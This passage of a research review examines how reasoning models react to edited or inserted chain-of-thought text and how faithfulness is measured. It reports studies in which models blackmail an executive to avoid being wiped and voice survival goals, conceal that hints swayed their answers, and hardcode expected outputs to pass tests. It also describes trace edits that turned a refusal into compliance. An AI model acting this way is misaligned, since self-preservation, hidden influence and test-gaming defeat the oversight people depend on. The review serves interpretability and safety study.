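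In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied how models react to improbable text by measuring entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads it over many. Entropy was three to four times lower when models read their own text than when they read text from elsewhere. This effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Part of the effect came from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. When G. and Lindsey pushed a model's activations towards the pattern for a surprising token, entropy rose.

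G. and Lindsey also tested text that conflicted with a plan. When asked to think of a food and explain why it's interesting, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct usually chooses a food before writing its first word. They made the model begin its answer with "Haggis is", both after this open request and after a request to describe haggis. That opening fits the second request but usually conflicts with the model's plan for the first. The rest of the answer had higher entropy after the open request, as it did in seven other subject areas. The model showed the opposite pattern before its training as an assistant, which suggests that the difference doesn't arise simply because open requests invite more varied text.

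Higher entropy makes a model more likely to depart from the inserted text. That could help it recover or send it off course, and G. and Lindsey didn't measure whether the model went back to its planned topic.

However, models don't always challenge improbable text. The models Tsui tested often missed errors in their own responses that they corrected in a user's message. On school maths problems, they wrote words such as "wait" and "but" nearly three times as often when the error was in the user's message. Tsui attributes this to training data. The typical example contained no such words in four ordinary instruction datasets, but 30 in one large set of reasoning-model output and 170 in another. Foreign steps are therefore probably a bigger problem in tests of reasoning models than in tests of ordinary ones.

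Copying the kinds of mistake a model makes doesn't solve the problem either, because an error is on-policy only at a point where the model might make it. Wu and colleagues planted realistic errors, and the problem remained.

### Reporting an edit and reverting from it

A model could recover from an edit because it detects that someone has tampered with its trace, or because a step looks wrong. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open reasoning models could detect tampering. It edited half the traces it gave them and warned them that a trace might have been changed. The models' verdicts were generally only a little better than chance, often even when the second half of a trace was missing or the whole trace came from another model. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

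The models were no better at judging their own traces than other models' traces. When Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had changed, and how, the models located a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent of cases. They located an irrelevant inserted step, which is much easier to find, in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases.

None of these edits was designed to introduce a mistake, so the results don't show how often a model would report "3 x 4 = 14" as tampering. They do suggest that the reasoning models in earlier sections, which routinely corrected wrong steps without any warning, were reacting to the error rather than to signs of tampering.

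Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured reporting and reverting on the same trials. They asked models to choose between harmless pairs, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions where a model made the same choice in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option (a prefill) and let the model continue. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

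Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the opposing prefills, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own unaltered text. The highest rate was for prefills presented as its thinking. These are the approximate results for that condition:

| | Moved away from the inserted position | Followed the inserted position |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the insertion when asked | 24% | 11% |
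| Did not flag it | 25% | 40% |

About half of the reversions came without a flag, and about a third of the flagged insertions still determined the choice. Across eight models, the accuracy of the flags was almost uncorrelated with how often the model reverted (0.08).

Flagging and reverting also depended on different features of the text. When another model reworded the prefill without changing its argument, the odds that Opus would flag it rose nearly fivefold, but the odds that it would revert hardly changed. When the prefill argued against Opus's preference instead of for it, the odds of reverting rose 32-fold, while the odds of flagging rose by only about 70%. If the same holds for reasoning steps, writing "3 x 4 = 14" in the model's own style might stop the model from identifying it as foreign, but wouldn't stop the model from correcting it.

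Wang and colleagues had another model label how Opus reverted in 596 continuations. It labelled 62.6% as having a soft turn such as "actually", 26.7% as referring directly to the earlier answer or the inserted text, and 40.3% as having no acknowledgement. These figures are rough. The model was told not to combine "no acknowledgement" with any other label, but the shares for that label and soft turns add up to more than 100%.

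The detection rates depend heavily on the question and the formatting. When Wang and colleagues used the prompt that worked best, Opus caught 95% of the prefills in its thinking. But in 97% of the thinking cases it flagged, Opus cited an unusual structure, mainly a visible thinking tag. Wang and colleagues used the tag because they couldn't insert text into the model's real hidden reasoning. In another experiment, the testing software added hidden tags to some messages, and Opus cited those as evidence too. Anyone running an edit test should therefore inspect the raw text that reaches the model to check whether the formatting is more unusual than the edit.

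Asking about tampering may also suggest the idea to the model. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) recorded unprompted reactions instead. While 19 open models answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word or phrase. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies noted that a word was out of place, and 12% to 48% still gave the correct answer. Fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been substituted. Models that tried to explain the odd word usually blamed a typo, their own joke, or the user. When "the" was changed to "canoe" in an answer about Australia's capital, one model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra."

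Surprisal on the tokens after a swap rose in all 19 models, whether or not they remarked on the swap. It rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which commented on the word in only 13% of its replies. Cetoli edited answers rather than reasoning traces, and the edits were severe enough to make most replies incoherent or fixated on the odd word, so these rates wouldn't apply to one false step in a trace. The experiment does show that a model can be disturbed by an edit, or repair it, without reporting the edit.

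G. and Lindsey found a possible reason for the gap. When they asked Llama whether its answer had been prefilled, it seemed to compare the answer's topic with a plan stored in its internal representation of the question. After the model had written its answer, they replaced the stored representation of the open request with that of the request for haggis, and the model stopped reporting the prefill. This comparison didn't use the surprise signal that raised the entropy. Asking a model whether its trace was edited is therefore a poor way to check whether the edit disturbed it.

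### Measuring a sentence by resampling

Macar and colleagues avoid inserted text by resampling, which means generating many continuations from the same point. They used a scenario in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Alex reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They then measured the importance of each sentence as follows:

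1. Remove the sentence, S, and everything after it.
2. Generate 100 continuations from that point, each of which begins with a new sentence, T.
3. Keep the continuations in which T differs in meaning from S.
4. Sort the final responses into six kinds, from acceptance of the wipe to explicit blackmail, and compare their distribution with the distribution when S is present.

Macar and colleagues compared the meanings of two sentences by using a small language model to turn each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the sentences are similar in meaning. They counted a pair as different if its similarity was below the median.

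The importance of S is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of outcomes:

> importance(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | T differs from S) ‖ p(outcome | S present) ]
>
> where D_KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all outcomes a, of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are the same. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the model blackmails 80% of the time with S and 60% without it. The importance is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. The score is never negative, so a sentence that encourages blackmail and one that discourages it can have the same importance.

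### Resilience

A model can undo this intervention too, by writing the missing content later. In the pen problem, a continuation might replace "3 x 4 = 12" with "Let me start with the boxes" and then write "3 x 4 = 12" on the next line. The trace would count as one without the multiplication because the first new sentence differs from the original, even though the multiplication is still there.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of interventions needed to keep a sentence's content from coming back. After removing the sentence, they search the continuation for the closest match to it. If the similarity is above a threshold, they add one to the count, cut the trace at the match and generate again from there. They stop when the closest match falls below the threshold or after a maximum number of rounds.

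They then recalculate importance using only traces in which the content never returned. If S was at position i and T_j is the new sentence at position j, the stricter score is

> importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | T_j differs from S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(outcome | S present) ]

By the simpler score, every type of sentence looked about equally important in the blackmail traces. By the stricter score, sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, had more influence than the rest. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes and a starting rate of 80%, a value of 0.003 would mean a change of about three percentage points.

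Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes. They call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive, since a model could have the goal of surviving without its influence showing in the text. The emails about the model's deletion are also still in its input, so it could keep the goal without writing it down.

### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

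Macar and colleagues also compared ways of adding a thought that might deter the model from blackmail, such as a doubt, an ethical concern or a different option. They wrote some sentences by hand and took others from another model's traces or from the same model's other traces. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept the ones with the intended meaning.

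The handwritten and borrowed sentences usually changed the blackmail rate very little. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some intended meanings they eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues found the same pattern in a second scenario, about whistleblowing, and when they inserted sentences at random positions instead of the five most important ones in each trace.

They also labelled the model's immediate reaction to each insertion, and repeated this on competition maths problems. The table gives the share of insertions that had no effect on the next few words and the share that changed the model's plan. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

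| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| From the same model's other traces | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
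| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones but affected the final decision far less. The model may have followed the handwritten thought briefly and then returned to blackmail, which would be self-repair over a longer stretch of text. The labels can't show whether a new plan lasted, because they cover only 128 characters on either side of the insertion.

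The examples suggest another explanation for the advantage of resampling, which is that the resampled sentences are more specific. In one trace, the handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model carried on discussing Kyle's keycard. In another, the model had been considering whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", and the model dropped the idea and considered writing to the board instead. The resampled sentence was an objection to a specific idea, while the handwritten one could have gone almost anywhere. Since a model responds only to the text, differences like this one must account for the whole advantage. A person who read the trace closely and wrote an equally specific objection might get the same effect.

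Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write the insertions. The agent's sentences were still less effective than resampled ones, so choosing likely words wasn't enough to match resampling.

The comparison may also favour resampling because of where the edits were made. An experimenter can insert a handwritten doubt anywhere, but can sample one only where the model has some tendency to doubt. Unless the handwritten sentences went in the same places as the sampled ones, position could explain some of the difference.

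On maths problems, resampled sentences were the kind that most often had no immediate effect, and handwritten sentences were the kind that most often shifted the plan. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. The advantage of on-policy text is therefore least certain on maths problems, which most edit tests use.

### Similarity, selection and cost

Whether a sentence counts as removed depends on the similarity threshold, and embedding similarity is a poor measure of the differences that matter in reasoning. Most embedding models produce nearly the same embedding for "3 x 4 = 12" and "3 x 4 = 14", although the second is false. A sentence proposing blackmail and one rejecting it may also score as similar because they share most of their words.

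Setting the threshold at the median is also a problem, because half of the pairs used to calculate it will count as different however alike they are. The resilience count also depends on length, because it uses the closest match among all the later sentences, and a longer continuation has more chances to produce a match. If each unrelated sentence had a 10% chance of passing the threshold, a continuation of 5 sentences would contain at least one false match 41% of the time, and a continuation of 30 sentences would contain one 96% of the time. Some differences in resilience between sentence types could therefore reflect where in the trace each type usually appears.

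The stricter importance score also selects traces by what happens after the intervention, which can mislead in the same way as selecting them by uptake. Continuations that end in blackmailing Kyle will normally include a plan to do so, which the others have no need for. Suppose removing a planning sentence has no effect, so 70 of 100 continuations still end in blackmail. The plan returns in 65 of those 70 and in 5 of the other 30. Of the 30 continuations in which it never returns, only 5 (17%) end in blackmail. Comparing that 17% with the original 70% gives an importance++ of 0.61, even though removing the sentence had no effect.

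Macar and colleagues reduce this problem by cutting the trace where the content returns and generating again from there, instead of only discarding traces. But the final filter still keeps only traces where the plan is absent, and it may be absent because of the model's decision. The high score for planning sentences is therefore weaker evidence than the low score for self-preservation, since statements about survival seldom kept returning and the filter had less to remove.

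The low score has a different weakness, because scores of 0.001 to 0.003 are lower than chance alone would produce on average. Two sets of 100 continuations from the same distribution, with an 80% blackmail rate, would have an average divergence of about 0.01. Either the calculation pooled many continuations, or the outcome hardly varied at those points, in which case no sentence there could have had much effect.

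*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives a related example in which a strong model evaluates a Boolean expression correctly no matter which step it resamples from. Resampling would then show that no step affects the answer, although the model might need to write some version of each one. The paper recommends measuring a step's effect on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where outcomes vary from run to run. For edit tests, that advice conflicts with the rule of choosing problems the model reliably solves with its trace.

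On-policy text also can't replace most inserted mistakes. If a model writes "3 x 4 = 14" once in 10,000 attempts, an experimenter would need about 10,000 samples to get it, and the model would then continue exactly as if the experimenter had typed it. Resampling can show whether the choice among the model's likely sentences matters, but not what the model would do with a false value that it would almost never produce.

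Macar and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs. If their 80 blackmail traces had 50 sentences each, sampling 100 continuations per sentence would mean generating 400,000 continuations, not counting the repeated rounds needed to measure resilience.

### Foreign text with large effects

Inserting off-policy text can control models very well, but it would work poorly if they generally ignored or repaired such text. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 questions had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. The researchers placed a hint in the trace to leave that item out. Plausible hints gave a reasonable excuse, and extreme hints gave hatred of humans as the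 reason.

The experiment produced 45,000 lists. This is how often they included the expected item:

| Model | No hint | Plausible hint | Extreme hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The extreme hints were very far off-policy, yet DeepSeek-R1 followed them more often than the plausible ones. Stronger wording may explain the difference, since the printed examples of extreme hints used "must avoid" instead of "should avoid" and repeated the ban in capitals.

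Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the extreme hint in 5.1% of its replies and the plausible one in 35.3%. These rates are probably too low, because the follow-up question apparently went to all 30,000 lists written with a hint, including those that still contained the item. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from lists that had dropped the item, it disclosed the plausible hint in about 63% of those cases and the extreme hint in only about 7%. A model can therefore follow foreign text without reporting it, just as Opus could revert from such text without saying so.

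A comparison of steering methods conflicts more directly with the results of Macar and colleagues. It tested ways to change reasoning models' behavior by editing their traces during generation, in five situations including blackmail. Inserting fixed steering text at random points worked best in most situations. On-policy resampling, which regenerated the text whenever certain words appeared, had little effect in any of them.

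But the two kinds of on-policy resampling selected sentences differently. In the steering comparison, the software rejected sentences containing words such as "leverage" and accepted whatever came next, which was usually the same plan in other words. Macar and colleagues would call that plan resilient. In their own insertion experiment, they searched the samples for a sentence with a particular meaning, such as a doubt about the plan, so the sentence they added pointed away from blackmail.

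The studies inserted different kinds of foreign text, too. Macar and colleagues inserted one sentence at a time, and most of their examples were open questions or doubts, such as "But is that ethical?" A model can answer such a question and carry on. The steering text often stated the desired conclusion, and the random method repeated it about every tenth of the trace. Repetition matters if the model repairs its reasoning after each insertion. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was reasoning towards refusing a harmful request when the software replaced the refusal with a promise to help. The model reconsidered and refused again. When the software replaced the second refusal, the model complied.

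Unlike maths problems, the lists in the experiment by Hao and colleagues have no correct answer. A model can find the error in "3 x 4 = 14" by multiplying again, but it can't check "I should avoid Einstein" that way. A model with a strong preference can still return to it, as Opus did in about half of the thinking trials. But Wang and colleagues had asked for inserted thoughts that favoured an option without reaching a conclusion, which left the model more room to choose another.

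Off-policy text that is only slightly foreign can also influence a model. Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from increasingly long portions of each trace. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the wrong answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The removed hint had influenced each sentence the model wrote, but no single step was odd enough to make the model abandon the reasoning.

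The experiments' different aims also explain part of the conflict. Someone steering a model only needs the inserted text to change what it does, and can add a new reason, repeat it, or state the conclusion. Someone testing a trace wants to know whether the model's own steps affected its answer. Hao and colleagues show that a model can act on what is in its trace, so traces are not always decorative. But a model listing scientists would not have written that it hated humans, so the drop from 99.7% to 26.4% doesn't measure how much the lists depended on DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning.

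## Separating the written route to the answer from the hidden one

Experimenters try to separate the written route, in which the answer depends on the text of the trace, from the hidden route, in which the model works from the question without using that text. To measure how much the answer depends on the text, they can swap in a trace that the same model wrote for a slightly different question. This requires no planted error, and the model can't write a correction because it has to answer straight after the trace. Most other designs leave the text unchanged and interfere with the model's internal states or weights.

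### Swapping traces between two versions of a question

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* does this with hints. A model reads a multiple-choice question x and writes a trace c. The experimenter then adds a hint that favours a different option, and the model writes a new trace c_h for the hinted question x_h. If p(question, trace) is the probability that the model chooses the hinted option after reading that question and that trace, the two effects are

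> Natural direct effect (NDE) = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
>
> Natural indirect effect (NIE) = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the model sees the hint but reads the trace it wrote without one. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is removed and the model reads the trace it wrote after seeing the hint, so this change must come through the text.

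Suppose the hint in the pen problem is "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 19", and the model chooses 19 this often:

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 2% | 60% |
| Question with the hint | 10% | 90% |

The direct effect is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, and the indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. They add up to 0.66, but the hint's total effect is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. The other 0.22 appears only when the hint and the new trace are both present. The written route accounts for 66% of the total effect, or 91% if the experimenter credits this 0.22 to the trace.

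The study applied these definitions to traces that didn't mention the hint, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for every model on every set, so a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was metadata that gave the answer outright, and the indirect effect was usually larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the right option in worked examples and the hinted option in the question.

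In one example, the model had to say what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it wrote that the path must be complete, or "closed". When metadata favoured "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and concluded that it must be open. Someone reading the second trace would see the bad argument but not the hint that led to it.

The method avoids planted errors and prevents written repair, but the model can still repair its answer internally. If it can work out the right option from the question, it may choose that option even when the trace supports the wrong one, which would lower the indirect effect.

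A bigger problem is that the sample traces in the paper all include their answers. A model that copied the answer from the last line would produce a large indirect effect even if it ignored the argument above it. It would also produce a small direct effect, because the old trace still contains the old answer. The indirect effects therefore show that the text matters, but not that the reasoning steps do. Cutting both traces before the answer first appears would help separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the stated answer.

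The study also reports that these traces lowered the combined probability of the other options. If a model puts all its probability on the option letters, this is equivalent to raising the probability of the remaining option. The two results can differ only when some probability goes to tokens that aren't options.

The results varied more among larger models. Llama 3.3 70B had positive indirect effects in several settings, but Qwen3-32B had negative ones for the metadata hint on both sets of questions. The traces Qwen3-32B wrote with that hint made the hinted option less likely when it was given them without the hint.

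### Patching the states at trace positions

In activation patching, researchers copy a model's hidden states (its activations at particular tokens) from one run into another and see how the output changes. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) use this to test whether an answer depends on the hidden states at the trace's tokens.

They run the model once with a trace and once without. At one layer, they replace the states at the trace positions with states from the run without a trace, then measure how far the log probability of a reference answer falls. As a control, they patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the trace and average over several draws. They count a rise in log probability as a drop of 0. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for that layer is

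> CMI = max(0, trace drop − control drop) / (trace drop + control drop)

If the two drops together are below a set threshold, the index is 0. The denominator also has a minimum value, which keeps very small drops from producing a large ratio.

If patching the trace lowers the log probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. Drops of 0.06 and 0.02 also give 0.5 if they clear the floors. The index therefore measures how specific the damage is to the trace, regardless of its size.

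These are some of the averages over all layers, from tests on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. A layer counts as active if its index is above zero:

| Model | Mean CMI | Active layers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
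| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that reasoning training explains why phi-4 scored far lower than Phi-4-mini-reasoning despite being nearly four times as large. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also had reasoning training, and they scored lowest of all.

The index misses any influence that has left the trace positions before the patched layer. Suppose that at layer 10 a model copies the 12 in "3 x 4 = 12" to the position where it will write the answer. Patching the trace positions at layer 20 then has no effect on the answer, although the model used the trace. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues explain this and warn that a near-zero index doesn't necessarily mean the model bypassed the trace, but their name for 1 − CMI, "Bypass", suggests that it does.

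The control may also be too weak. A model computes the state at each token from that token and the text before it. If both runs begin with the same instructions and question, the states at the question's tokens are therefore identical, and patching them changes nothing. A control made up mostly of such positions would give a drop near zero, so almost any damage from patching the trace would look specific to the trace.

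Patching rules out written repair, because the text stays fixed and the model only scores an answer, but it doesn't rule out the repair McGrath and colleagues found inside networks, where later layers make up for a loss. The model can also draw on the question again at any later layer. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), which also tests explanations by activation patching, presents the method as a way to avoid unnatural input, but Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that patching can itself put a model into unnatural states.

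Patching also can't isolate the written route, because the tests with filler suggest that some models can use trace positions for hidden computation as well as text. Patching would remove both, and both would count toward the trace's effect in the index. Swapping traces avoids this problem because the model computes new states for the new text.

### Measuring the flow of information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, want measures that work on any task without a specially designed hint or edit. They write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, and set three requirements for a faithful trace:

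- **Sufficiency.** The trace should settle the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) should be low.
- **Completeness.** Once the trace is known, the prompt should add almost nothing about the answer, so the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) should be near 0.
- **Necessity.** Changing the trace should change the answer.

For sufficiency, they have a separate reference model read the trace and measure its uncertainty about the answer. For completeness and necessity, they use attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes the state of a later one. They stop the answer's tokens from attending to either the prompt or the trace, and compare the resulting probabilities with the normal ones:

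> KL direct effect = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ]
>
> KL necessity = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ]

A second pair of measures uses gradients. Both are based on how strongly a tiny change in each token's embedding would affect the model's loss on the answer. The prompt's share of the total measures the direct route, and the trace's share measures necessity.

To check these measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but less faithful on KL necessity.

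That reversal has a plausible explanation. The prompt contained the hint, and the model had given the hinted answer, so it could still copy that answer from the hint when the trace was hidden. A small change in its probabilities therefore doesn't show that it had ignored the trace. Hiding the trace measures whether the model could do without it, and the change will be small whenever the model has another good way to reach the answer.

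Jia and colleagues also found that when a model is almost certain of its answer, the KL direct effect varies erratically with the little uncertainty that remains. They therefore rely mainly on the gradients.

The evidence for the gradients is thin. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. The test also measured faithfulness by whether the trace mentioned the hint, a criterion that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes.

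Gradient shares also depend on the trace's length. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with a gradient of 2 each, and every trace token has a gradient of 1. If we exclude the answer's own tokens, the prompt's share is 33% when the trace has 400 tokens and 9.5% when it has 1,900. The longer trace would look more faithful just because it is longer.

The masks also leave part of the hidden route open. When the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt, they can still attend to the trace positions, whose states already contain information from the prompt. Anything the model worked out at those positions without writing it down is therefore counted as coming from the trace. The gradient measure attributes that route to the prompt instead, because a change in the prompt's embeddings also changes the states at the trace positions. The model writes no new text under any of these measures, so explicit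 correction can't affect them.

Jia and colleagues used a more direct comparison while training Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic. Each question included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. They changed the guessed number either in the question or in the trace, and measured how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities:

> (shift from the trace − shift from the question) / (shift from the trace + shift from the question)

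If changing the trace shifts the probabilities by 0.9 and changing the question shifts them by 0.1, the difference is 0.8. A negative difference means that the answer follows the question's copy of the guess more than the trace's. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the difference became more negative during training. It stayed near or above zero under CoT Gradient, a method in which only the trace positions can contribute directly to parameter updates. However, the comparison requires the guess to appear in both the question and the trace, and the ordinarily trained model seldom mentioned it in the trace.

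CoT Gradient also made some misbehaviour easier to see. On a code-repair task, models learned to pass the visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs. Models given ordinary training almost never mentioned this in their traces, while those trained with CoT Gradient still hardcoded the outputs but usually mentioned it.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

Jia and colleagues' masks hide a whole trace from the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, hide one sentence from everything after it. They keep the text fixed, block all attention to that sentence in every layer and head, and measure how the model's predictions change for each later token. They then average the log of the KL divergence over the tokens of each later sentence to get the hidden sentence's direct effect on it.

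The block covers every layer, so later tokens can't pick up information from the hidden sentence before the block takes effect, as they can when researchers patch a single layer. The model also can't rewrite anything. But later sentences may repeat what the hidden one contained. If an experimenter hides "3 x 4 = 12" and the next line reads "12 + 5 = 17", the model can still read the 12 there. It can also recompute the 12 from the question.

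Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten maths problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. They compared the results of blocking attention with those of resampling, which measures a sentence's total effect on later ones. The average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They call these values substantial, given the noise and the difference between direct and total effects. But if the two methods are expected to disagree, a weak correlation is little evidence that either is accurate. They acknowledge that blocking attention gives the model input unlike anything in its training, and that they didn't formally examine error correction.

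Even so, their main example shows how attention blocking could help explain a correction. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20. It then decides to check (sentence 12), converts the number to 419,430 in decimal, and gets 19. It notices the discrepancy (sentence 43), repeats its calculations, and explains that the leading zero doesn't count (sentence 66). Blocking attention to sentence 12 had an especially strong effect on sentences 43 and 66. Applied to an edited trace, the same method could show whether a line such as "3 x 4 is 12, not 14" depends on the edited step or only on the question.

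The example also shows a weakness of tests that force an immediate answer. Sentence 13, which begins the conversion to decimal, greatly raised the chance of a correct answer when the model could continue from it. Forcing an answer right after that sentence didn't show this effect because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. Across all the traces, forced answers made calculations look most important, whereas resampling made plans and expressions of doubt look more important.

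### Unlearning the content of a step

If an experimenter removes a fact from the trace, the model may still remember it. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove the fact from the model's weights. If the trace says that electricity needs a closed path, they train the model to find that sentence less likely, then ask the question again. Their procedure is as follows:

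1. Have the model answer a multiple-choice question with and without a trace, and keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the trace into sentences.
3. For one sentence, lower the probability of its content words over five rounds of training, while keeping the model's predictions on sentences from other traces close to the original.
4. Ask for the answer with no trace.
5. Restore the original model and repeat with the next sentence.

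They count a trace as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. To check the unlearning, they measure how much less likely the sentence has become, how many answers to 20 other questions stay the same, and whether the model's score on a general exam falls.

The test keeps the model from silently restoring a missing fact from memory, which it can still do after any edit to the text. The test also rules out explicit correction, since the model writes nothing before answering. The model could still recover by another line of reasoning, or from a memory that the training failed to weaken.

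The result measures whether the hidden route relies on the same facts that the trace states, which is closer to the definition of faithfulness than what most edit tests measure. It doesn't measure whether the model uses its written text, because the final question comes without a trace. The first step of the procedure also excludes every question on which the trace changed the model's answer, where the written route matters most.

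Tutek and colleagues compared their unlearning test with inserting mistakes into the written reasoning, using four models and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 combinations. On a set of science questions, unlearning changed 39.6% of Llama 3 8B's answers and mistakes changed 16.2%. But on StrategyQA, unlearning changed 22.2% of Phi-3's answers and mistakes changed 49.7%. The researchers conclude that tests that edit the text may underestimate faithfulness.

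The comparison favours unlearning, because a trace passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, while the other test alters only one sentence. Unlearning also does some general damage, changing between 0.5% and 5.2% of the answers to other questions, depending on the model and dataset. If each round of unlearning has a 3% chance of changing an answer by accident, a trace with five sentences has a 14% chance of passing by accident.

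How much damage the experimenter tolerates largely determines the result. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports what happened when its researchers varied the learning rate, which controls how strongly each update changes the weights, for Gemma 3 4B on easy science questions:

| Learning rate | Fall in the sentence's probability | Other answers unchanged | Traces counted as faithful |
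|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.8% | 100.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.000005 | 26.9% | 96.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.00001 | 48.1% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| 0.0001 | 78.7% | 30.8% | 100.0% |

Tutek and colleagues saw a similar relationship in their data, with a correlation of 0.935 between the strength of the unlearning and the share of traces that passed. They take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. The table suggests another explanation, that a model damaged badly enough will change its answer to any question. A sham test would help decide between the two. The experimenter would make the model unlearn a sentence from an unrelated trace to the same degree, then ask the original question.

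Tutek and colleagues also describe their rate as a lower bound, since an unchanged answer may mean that the unlearning failed or that the model had another valid line of reasoning. They are right about unchanged answers, but accidental changes raise the rate. The method suits facts better than calculations. It would be hard to apply to the pen problem, because making a model forget that 3 × 4 is 12 would probably affect much of its other arithmetic.

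### Steps that matter when other steps are damaged

The score that Zhao and colleagues devised to expose backups, which they call the true-thinking score, combines the effect of altering a step when the earlier steps are intact with its effect when they are damaged. If y is the model's original answer, the calculation is

> Effect with earlier steps intact = P(y | intact, step kept) − P(y | intact, step altered)
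>
> Effect with earlier steps damaged = P(y | damaged, step kept) − P(y | damaged, step altered)
>
> Score = half the sum of the absolute values of the two effects

This design uses false numbers, but the model has to answer immediately, so it can repair the error only through hidden recomputation. When the earlier steps are damaged and a correct check leads the model back to the right answer, the check's score rises and the trace does not look unused.

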